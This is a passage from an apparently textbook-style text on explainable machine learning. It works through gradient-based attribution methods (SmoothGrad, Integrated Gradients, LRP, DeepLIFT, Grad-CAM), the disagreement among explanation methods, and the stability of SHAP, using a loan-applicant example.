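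Some saturation comes from the choice of which output to explain. A network usually adds up evidence into a score and then squashes the score into a probability between 0 and 1. At a probability of 99%, the squashing makes every slope about 25 times smaller than at 50%. This doesn't change the ranking of one applicant's features, but it makes attributions hard to compare between applicants. Explaining the score instead of the probability avoids this problem, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend it for their own method.

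### SmoothGrad: averaging the slope over noisy copies

Maps of raw gradients look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the picture that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the slopes fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved from one picture to another that looked identical to a person, and the slopes for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random Gaussian noise to the input, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages:

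SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ gradient of f at (x + noise).

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" found that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps changed little after 50 samples.

In the running example, averaging the two slopes, x2² and 2·x1·x2, over noise with standard deviation σ gives (1 + σ², 6). LIME's linear fit gave the same coefficients when we left out its distance weights.

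Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME agree in expectation when they use the same Gaussian noise. This version of LIME has no distance weights, bins or limit on the number of features. In a linear fit with independent features, a feature's coefficient is its covariance with the output divided by the feature's variance, σ². By Stein's lemma, this covariance equals σ² times the average slope when the noise is Gaussian. The coefficient therefore equals the average slope, which is what SmoothGrad computes.

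SmoothGrad and the simplified LIME therefore estimate the same quantity and differ mainly in how many samples they need. Each SmoothGrad sample yields a gradient, which has one number for every feature, while each LIME sample yields a single prediction. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of samples that guarantees a given precision grows logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than linearly for the simplified LIME. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds, and SmoothGrad converged with fewer than LIME.

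The equality also means that SmoothGrad has LIME's neighbourhood problem, so with enough noise it ranks x1 first in the running example, as LIME does. A little noise doesn't fix saturation either. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.2 almost never reaches the sloping part of the function. Noise with σ = 1 reaches it 16% of the time, so SmoothGrad gives x a score of 0.16 when it should give 1.

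Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, on a sample of 200 pictures, and acknowledged that the original speckle might accurately describe what the network does. A tidier map may look more plausible, but that doesn't show it is more accurate. The added noise can also push inputs out of their valid range, since a fully black pixel has a 50% chance of becoming "blacker than black". *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these impossible values leave noise in the maps, and reports that their share reached 12.6% in a simple experiment.

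### Integrated Gradients: adding up slopes along a path

Saturation is a problem because the gradient gives the model's slope only at the input. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, adds up the slopes along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

The method draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. A number α marks the position on the line, x′ + α(x − x′), and runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. As α increases, feature i moves at speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so it changes the output at the rate

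(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (slope of f in feature i at that position).

Adding this up over the whole line gives the attribution of feature i:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Completeness follows because, at every position, the features' rates add up to the output's rate of change. Adding up the output's rate of change from start to finish gives its total change, f(x) − f(x′), so the attributions also add up to this change.

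For the running example with baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (3α, α). The slope in x1 is x2² = α², and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/3. The slope in x2 is 2·x1·x2 = 6α², with an integral of 2. The attributions are therefore

- x1: 3 · 1/3 = 1
- x2: 1 · 2 = 2

The attributions add up to 3, as they should. With baseline (0, 1), x2 starts at its final value and doesn't change, so its attribution is 0. The slope in x1 is 1 all along the line, so x1's attribution is 3·1 = 3.

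| Baseline | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree when only one feature differs from the baseline, because completeness then requires that feature to receive the whole change in output. When both features differ from a baseline of (0, 0), SHAP adds one whole feature at a time, whereas Integrated Gradients raises both together. The three factors in the output x1·x2·x2 then grow in step, and two of them are x2, so Integrated Gradients gives x2 two-thirds of the credit.

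### The axioms behind the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could show which attribution method was right, because a bad result might come from the method, the model or unnatural test inputs. They argued from axioms instead, meaning properties that any good method should have:

- *Sensitivity.* If the input and baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
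- *Implementation invariance.* Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- *Linearity.* The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- *Completeness.* The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.
- *Symmetry.* Two features that play interchangeable roles, with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal attributions.

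The first half of the sensitivity axiom requires that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output also differs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The gradient fails this requirement when the function saturates. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 instead averages the slope along the line from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for half of that line and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2·½ = 1, which correctly equals the change in output.

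Integrating along a different path gives a different method. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always respects symmetry. But SHAP with one baseline also satisfies all the axioms by averaging over several paths, one for each order of adding the features, so the axioms don't determine a unique method. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while SHAP gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective".

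They also give a practical argument for the straight line. SHAP's paths pass through mixtures of the input and the baseline that may be unrealistic, while a straight line from a black image to a photograph passes only through darker versions of the photograph. The advantage is smaller for data about loan applicants, because a point halfway along the line might have an impossible value, such as 1.5 missed payments.

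### Choosing a baseline and checking the sum

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. The score alone isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. For pictures, they suggest a black image. For text, they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros, although no real sentence has that representation.

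A black image used as the baseline has the same problem as gradient times input, because black pixels don't differ from the baseline and so get no attribution. For a loan, no applicant is a neutral baseline. Someone with zero income and an age of zero would be very unusual, so approved applicants are again a better comparison. In Koenen and Wright's simulation, X2 averaged 2, so its average contribution was about 2 compared with zero and about 0 compared with the average. Both are correct, but only the second shows an ordinary applicant that her X2 was typical.

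Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct one, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Completeness makes this error easy to check. In the running example, their formula gives attributions that add up to 3.23 with 20 points, an error of almost 8%, and 3.09 with 50 points. If the error is large, the calculation needs more points. Even when it is small, the baseline may still be a poor choice.

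Researchers have used the method to find faults in networks. In a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. A flaw in the network's design made it treat such atoms alike. The researchers also acknowledge that their attributions, like all the others discussed here, list each feature's contribution but don't show how the features interact or what logic the network follows.

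### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works through the network itself. It starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

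relevance sent from unit j to unit i = (zᵢⱼ / Σ z) · Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times the weight of its connection to j, and Σ z is the sum of these products over all units feeding into j. The relevance in every layer adds up to the same score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compares this conservation rule to Kirchhoff's laws for circuits, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

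DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, also works backwards, but it passes on differences from a baseline, which it calls a reference input. For a ReLU or a similar unit, its Rescale rule computes a multiplier, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as slopes do, but they measure the whole change from the reference, so they can be nonzero even where the slope is zero.

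These rules suit layers that add up weighted inputs. The running example doesn't do this, so a different function is used here. Suppose a lender gives one penalty point for each missed payment, forgives one missed payment, and takes off a point for each year the applicant has been a customer. The penalty can't fall below zero, so with x1 = 3 missed payments and x2 = 1 year, it is ReLU(3 − 1 − 1) = 1.

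LRP starts with a relevance of 1 and divides it in proportion to the weighted inputs, 3 and −1, which total 2. The missed payments get 3/2 · 1 = 1.5 and the year as a customer gets −1/2 · 1 = −0.5, which add up to 1. This version of the rule leaves out constants in the formula, such as the forgiven payment.

DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference, here (0, 0). From the reference to the input, the total before the ReLU rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2, and the output after the ReLU rises from 0 to 1, a change of 1. The multiplier is the ratio of the output change to the total change, ½, so the missed payments get 3·½ = 1.5 and the year gets −1·½ = −0.5.

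A second network could compute the same penalty for every possible applicant with the formula ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2), which subtracts the forgiven payment first and the years afterwards. But its last layer receives 2 and −1, which already add up to 1, so LRP passes them back unchanged. DeepLIFT gives the same answer, because the first ReLU turns a change of 3 into a change of 2.

| Method | One ReLU | Two ReLUs |
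|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| LRP, leaving out constants | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) from (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

Sundararajan and colleagues used slightly more complex versions of these two networks to show that LRP and DeepLIFT break implementation invariance. They object that training could produce either network by chance, and the explanation would then change for no reason that matters to the person it concerns. This objection is strong for a refused applicant but weaker for a developer who wants to know how the network reaches its answer, because the two networks calculate it differently.

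The objection also depends on the LRP rule. LRP-0 assigns constants a share of the relevance, and Koenen and Wright note that for networks built from ReLUs it gives the same results as gradient times input. It would return (3, −1) for both networks, with the remaining −1 going to the forgiven payment. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, which otherwise gets close to zero when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. That number absorbs some relevance, so the total is no longer exact. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, different rules suit different layers, so saying only that LRP was used doesn't fully describe the method.

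DeepLIFT also has more than one rule. For a network that computes min(x1, x2), the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately and gives each input half the credit here, as SHAP does. But they preferred Rescale for the early layers of their DNA network, because RevealCancel can pass credit to weak signals that the unit had correctly filtered out as noise.

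In their tests on handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input at finding which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. They concluded that saturation was probably uncommon in that network, so although the problem is real, its severity depends on the model.

### Grad-CAM: a coarse map for images

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan a picture for small patterns and then for combinations of them. The last scanning layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, and each shows where in the picture the network found one kind of pattern. Grad-CAM explains the score for a class in three steps:

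1. Compute the slope of the class score in every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the slopes over each map to get one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative totals with 0.

Suppose a picture contains a tiger cat and a dog. One feature map is 4 at the cat's stripes, and another is 2 at the dog's muzzle. Their weights for the class "tiger cat" are 0.5 and −1. The combined map is 4·0.5 = 2 at the stripes and 2·(−1) = −2 at the muzzle. The last step changes the −2 to 0, so the final map highlights only the cat. It would highlight the muzzle if it used the weights for "dog".

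The map's resolution is low. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 × 14 cells, enough to locate the cat but not to show whether its stripes or its ears mattered. They sharpened the map by multiplying it by a pixel-level map from *guided backpropagation*, which discards negative slopes at every ReLU during the backward pass. Discarding negative slopes produces sharp images but can hide features that counted against the class. Guided backpropagation also fails tests that replace the network's learned weights with random ones.

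To test Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions and compared them with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. For the network's top guess, the error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps. These errors include the 30.4% of cases in which the network misidentified the object. The comparison measures plausibility, since a map scores well if it highlights the object. Grad-CAM also isn't complete in general, because averaging the slopes discards information and the final step removes all the negative evidence.

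### What the methods need and what they cost

All these methods need more access to the model than LIME or SHAP, which need only its predictions. In the table, a *pass* is one run of the network, forwards or backwards. A backward pass takes roughly as long as one or two forward passes.

| Method | Access to the model | Passes per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | Slopes of the output in the inputs | 1 forward, 1 backward |
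| SmoothGrad | The same | About 50 of each |
| Integrated Gradients | The same, plus a baseline | Usually 20–300 of each |
| LRP | Weights and values of every layer, plus rules for them | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | The same, plus a reference | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | Values and slopes at one convolutional layer | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |

The difference in speed can be large. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, timed several methods on small networks with 20 input features. For each test set of 1,000 rows, gradient times input took about 0.01 seconds, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps took 2 seconds, LIME took about 15 seconds, and a version of SHAP for neural networks took 33 seconds. All of these are fast enough for a single applicant, but the difference matters for large networks or millions of decisions.

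LRP and DeepLIFT need few passes through the network but more programming, because someone has to write a rule for every kind of operation in it. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work for LRP by using the record of operations that training software already keeps for computing gradients. The method follows that record backwards, passing relevance back at each step.

None of these methods can get a useful slope from an ordinary decision tree, because its output is flat between splits and jumps at them. A bank that rents a model and receives only its predictions can't run a backward pass, but it could estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn. For Alice's application, this would take only a few dozen runs of the model.

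## How often do methods agree about the same prediction?

The methods described so far disagree about which input of f(x1, x2) = x1·x2² matters more at the point (3, 1). Depending on the method, it is x1, x2, or neither. Explanations of real models conflict too. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists, measured how much six methods agreed, and asked practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations. The figures below come from the paper's 2024 journal version.

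### What counts as disagreement

Of the 25 interviewees, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited the interviewees through explainable machine-learning groups at three technology and finance companies in the United States, so the figures describe regular users of these methods, not data scientists in general.

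All but one of the interviewees thought that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP's numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. The interviewees instead compared which features came in the top five or ten, in what order, and with what sign. One had seen a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and called this "a clear disagreement".

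Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain Alice's predicted risk as follows:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | +0.12 | −0.10 |
| Loan duration | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Job | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Age | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The measures rank features by size, ignoring sign. Method A's order is savings, duration, job, age, and method B's is savings, job, duration, age. For the top three features (k = 3), the scores are:

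| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top-k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.8 |
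| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 5/6 |

The last two measures use all four features, or any set the user picks. The same two explanations agree perfectly by one measure and not at all by another, so an agreement score means little without the name of the measure. Rank agreement is especially strict because an extra feature at the top of one list moves every other feature down a place, and the score can fall to 0 even though the lists are nearly the same.

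### Agreement on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Two of their four datasets were tables: COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The other two were AG News, which contains sentences from news articles, and ImageNet, which contains photographs. For methods that use sampling, the researchers drew enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so sampling noise can't account for much of the disagreement.

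For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. For those defendants, features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. The count doesn't measure how often this happened for each pair.

Feature agreement on COMPAS was somewhat higher, but much of that agreement comes from the small number of features. The researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71% on average. They counted any agreement below 75% as a non-trivial disagreement, though 75% is barely above chance. Random lists would have a rank agreement of only 14%, so the two measures have very different chance baselines.

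On news text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 by chance. The lists contained 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence, so most pairs put the same word in the same position about once per list or less. Some pairs agreed much more on which words mattered than on their order. For example, gradient and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with about 0.25 by chance. The classifier was an LSTM, and the figures may not hold for transformers, which have largely replaced LSTMs in language tasks.

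The photographs gave both the highest and the lowest agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of a picture, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units matters. This is plausible because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so their ranking within a region is close to arbitrary. But the two figures also come from different pairs of methods, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad already disagreed on COMPAS, which is a tabular dataset.

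Softer measures showed less disagreement. One of them gives partial credit when a feature's positions in the two lists differ by only a place or two, and it showed higher agreement on COMPAS. Agreement was sometimes lower on German Credit, which has more features than COMPAS, but it didn't change drastically with the number of features in a further test on datasets with up to 128. The main exception was the largest dataset, where LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods.

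In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) compared SHAP and LIME explanations of a credit model built from data on 32,581 loan applications. They ranked the model's 17 input columns by average importance, using 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, while random lists would share about six. But the top-three lists shared only one, and LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

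For the eight shared features, Kendall's τ was 0.43. This statistic is the share of pairs of features that the two methods ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in the opposite order. The methods agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs and disagreed on eight. With so few features, chance alone would often produce a result like this (p = 0.18), so the test doesn't settle whether the methods agree on the order. The average τ between SHAP's rankings for the model's five components was 0.78, so in this case changing the explanation method altered the ranking more than changing the component did.

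These are global rankings from one dataset, so they don't show how often SHAP and LIME agree about a single applicant. Averaging across applicants can hide disagreements that cancel out.

### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. In 68% of their responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers hand-picked the cases, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. The main text describes the cases as having high disagreement, but an appendix describes them as those with the highest rank correlation, which would favour agreement.

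When participants saw a disagreement, they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP most often, 66.7% of the time, and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

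Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky if the purpose is to find faults in a model. Anyone who did this with the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" would have rejected the correct explanation and missed the fault.

The researchers also asked how participants settled disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 people who had reported such disagreements, seven used personal rules such as "picking their favorite method", five had no clear approach, and two measured how well each explanation matched the model. The first two groups make up the headline figure of 86% who used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, but their answers give little sign of an accepted procedure.

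One participant who answered "it depends" wrote that the choice depended on whether one wanted to compare someone with a baseline or to understand the model's immediate local behaviour. The others mostly missed this reason.

### One function, many correct answers

The running example supports that answer. Every row in the table below is a correct result for f(x1, x2) = x1·x2² at (3, 1). The table also includes occlusion, a method that resets one feature at a time and records how far the output falls.

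| Method and setting | x1 | x2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 6 | x2 |
| Simplified LIME or SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 1.01 | 6 | x2 |
| Simplified LIME or SmoothGrad, σ = 3 | 10 | 6 | x1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 6 | x2 |
| Occlusion, resetting to 0 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | x2 |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | x1 |
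| SHAP or Integrated Gradients, baseline (3, 0) | 0 | 3 | x2 |

The results differ because the methods measure different quantities, use different baselines and neighbourhoods, and split interactions differently. Occlusion, for example, assigns the full output of 3 to each of the two features, because resetting either one to 0 reduces the output to 0.

Sarpong and Commey give a similar list of the choices that define an attribution method: what counts as an absent feature, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of variations, and the rule for passing relevance through a network. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and propose that researchers report these choices with their results.

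### Explanations as local approximations

Much of this variety fits into one formula. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat an explanation as a simple model g that approximates the full model f around an input x₀. The method draws random changes ξ from a distribution Z, applies them to x₀, and picks the simple model with the smallest average loss:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z.

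The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f on the changed inputs. It compares either their outputs or their slopes. If g is linear, different choices of Z and ℓ give eight known methods:

| Method | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking towards none | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (a simplified LIME) | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
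| Gradient times input | Scaling the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Scaling the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Switching features off, with more weight on smaller changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switching features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switching features one at a time | Outputs |

Integrated Gradients fits the formula because it averages the slopes along the straight line from a baseline of zeros to the input, and scaling the input by factors between 0 and 1 produces that line.

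This account predicts which methods should agree. The gradient is SmoothGrad with almost no noise, and gradient times input is Integrated Gradients with almost no scaling. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within both of these pairs and consistently more disagreement between methods from different pairs. We would have no reason to expect that pattern if the disagreements came from random errors in the methods. However, the account doesn't cover DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, which don't fit the formula.

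Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. No matter how well an explanation matches the model in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). Here d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any simple model of the same kind as the explanation could achieve. The proof finds an input where the explanation's error is at least this large and builds a neighbourhood that includes it.

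In the running example, the best linear model very close to (3, 1) is x1 + 6·x2 − 6. At (3.01, 1.01) it gives 3.07, close to the function's value of 3.0705. But at (3, −1) it gives −9, while the function gives 3. The theorem guarantees that such failures exist for any function that isn't linear, but they may occur only on inputs that don't matter in practice. For example, if x2 is a number of missed payments, it can't be −1.

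Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods with a test called model recovery. If the model is as simple as the explanation, the explanation should reproduce it exactly. For the linear model 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2, the gradient passes because it returns the coefficients, 0.7 and 0.3. Gradient times input fails because it returns the terms of the sum, 0.7·x1 and 0.3·x2.

Koenen and Wright would reverse that verdict. They hold that, for a linear model, each feature's ideal attribution is proportional to its coefficient times its value, which is what gradient times input returns. They reject the gradient as a standard for methods meant to divide an output among the features. A test can therefore favour a method simply because the test's designers wanted a rate of change instead of a contribution. Model recovery is a good test for someone who wants to predict how the output responds to small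 changes, but it doesn't show that contributions are wrong.

### Does disagreement mean that the methods are unreliable?

Krishna and colleagues warn that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations. They found that methods disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. They suggest that complex models make the true explanation harder to find, so different methods produce different false ones.

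We would also expect that result if the methods measure different things. In a complex model, the slope at one point can be very different from the average slope over a region, so two accurate methods can disagree more. The greater disagreement therefore doesn't favour either interpretation.

Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS but attributed it mainly to the choice of quantity and baseline. The methods often ranked the features differently within one defendant's explanation. But when the researchers compared one feature's attributions across all the defendants, the methods correlated highly, except for the plain gradient methods.

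In a linear model, attributions computed with two different baselines can correlate perfectly across people but rank the features differently for one person. For 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2, changing the baseline of x2 from 0 to 9 lowers everyone's attribution for x2 by 2.7, so the old and new attributions for x2 still correlate perfectly. But for a person at (1, 10), the attributions change from (0.7, 3) to (0.7, 0.3), which moves x1 ahead of x2.

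Even explanations with opposite signs can both be correct. Suppose each bankruptcy adds 0.1 to an applicant's predicted risk, and she has one. The gradient is +0.1. If the background data consists of refused applicants who average two bankruptcies, her SHAP value is −0.1, because she has fewer than they do. Both values describe the model accurately, but the interviewee who saw bankruptcy change sign would have trusted the prediction with only one of the two explanations.

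Much of the measured disagreement therefore seems to arise because the methods answer different questions, but that doesn't justify all of it. SmoothGrad and simplified LIME should agree if they use the same noise and enough samples, and KernelSHAP should agree with an exact calculation that uses the same background. If either pair disagrees, at least one of the two results contains an error. Disagreement also remains a practical problem because a list of features doesn't show which question the method answers, and Alice will read any of these lists as the reasons for her refusal.

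### Averaging the methods

One response to disagreement between methods is to combine several explanations into one. Averaging works well when the methods measure the same thing and their errors are independent, but less well when they measure different things.

In the running example, the gradient is (1, 6), and SHAP with baseline (0, 1) gives (3, 0). The two lists are on different scales, so anyone averaging them must first decide whether and how to rescale them.

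| Rescaling | Average for x1 | Average for x2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | x2 |
| Each list adds up to 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | x1 |
| Smallest value becomes 0, largest becomes 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

The ranking depends entirely on the rescaling, which is unrelated to the model. Pratama and Tseng used the last of these options to combine SHAP and LIME, and likewise concluded that their combined order isn't a consensus of anything. They recommend combining only the sets of important features, for example by keeping those that appear in both lists. This is safer, but it can leave nothing to report. The refused applicant with four risk factors would receive an empty notice, because the original two shared no reasons.

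A combined score can also hide the conflict from whoever reads the result. Pratama and Tseng passed the top four combined features to a language model, which wrote a short explanation for the loan officer. In one case they audited, the text described the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as raising the risk, although all three lowered it according to the combined scores. It also left out the loan amount, which had the largest score. We can't estimate a failure rate from one case, and the error arose after the averaging. But a loan officer who read only that text would have had no sign of either problem.

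### Training models on which methods agree

Another response is to train the model so that different methods explain its predictions similarly. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks for accuracy while penalizing poorly correlated attributions from two methods, the gradient and Integrated Gradients. A parameter λ controlled the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

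On a California housing dataset, pairwise rank agreement between those two methods rose from 87% to 96% on unseen data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty didn't include, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

Explanations can agree and still be useless, so Schwarzschild and colleagues tested them by adding random features that could not help with the prediction. LIME put at least one of these features in its top five for 11.8% of the electricity inputs before consensus training and 9.1% afterwards. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the share fell from 43.1% to below 1%. The explanations still separated useful features from noise, but the test doesn't show whether they ranked the useful features correctly.

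Consensus training also made the networks closer to linear, which helps to explain the result. The slope of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the size of the neighbourhood doesn't matter. But linearity can't be the whole explanation, because agreement hardly improved when the researchers made other networks more linear with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small. Methods can disagree even about a perfectly linear model. For 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2, for example, a method that reports coefficients can disagree with one that reports contributions.

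The main objection is that methods can agree with each other without being faithful to the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept this, and say that agreement doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable. They present agreement as a sanity check that makes the choice of method matter less. A lender could reasonably make its decisions with a consensus-trained model and explain that model. But it couldn't use those explanations to justify refusals made by the model it replaced, which may have relied on different features.

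Making models simpler may be a better reason for consensus training than making explanation methods agree. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a local explanation reveals nothing about a model's decision function unless one also knows that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. If consensus training makes a model simpler, its explanations might therefore reveal more about it. The benefit would come from the simplicity, which a developer could measure directly.

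Krishna and colleagues suggest a less technical remedy, which is to decide what the explanation is for and then choose the method that fits. SHAP with approved applicants as the background could compare Alice with people who got a loan, while a gradient in comparable units could find the small change that would move her score fastest. The order matters because a lender that runs six methods before deciding which question to ask can pick whichever list of reasons is most convenient.

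## Does the same method give a stable explanation?

A lender that uses only one method can still get several explanations of the same loan refusal. If rerunning the method changes the explanation, the difference comes from the method, because nothing else has changed. But if a detail of the application changes or the lender retrains its model, the reasons for the decision may change, and a faithful explanation would then have to change too.

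### Rerunning SHAP on the same applicant

The gradient, LRP, TreeSHAP, and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline are deterministic, so they return the same numbers every time. The results of LIME and KernelSHAP vary between runs. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, attribute this variation to the background data that the method happens to sample and to approximations that reduce computation, such as trying only some sets of features.

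Alice's two lists, which had nothing in common, come from a larger experiment by Hwang and colleagues. They trained five types of model (a decision tree, two tree ensembles and two neural networks) on each of four datasets. Keeping each model fixed, they ran SHAP five times for every person in the test data, drawing 100 new background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table shows the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, whose top-three lists changed most often.

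| Dataset | Features | People explained | Run pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% |

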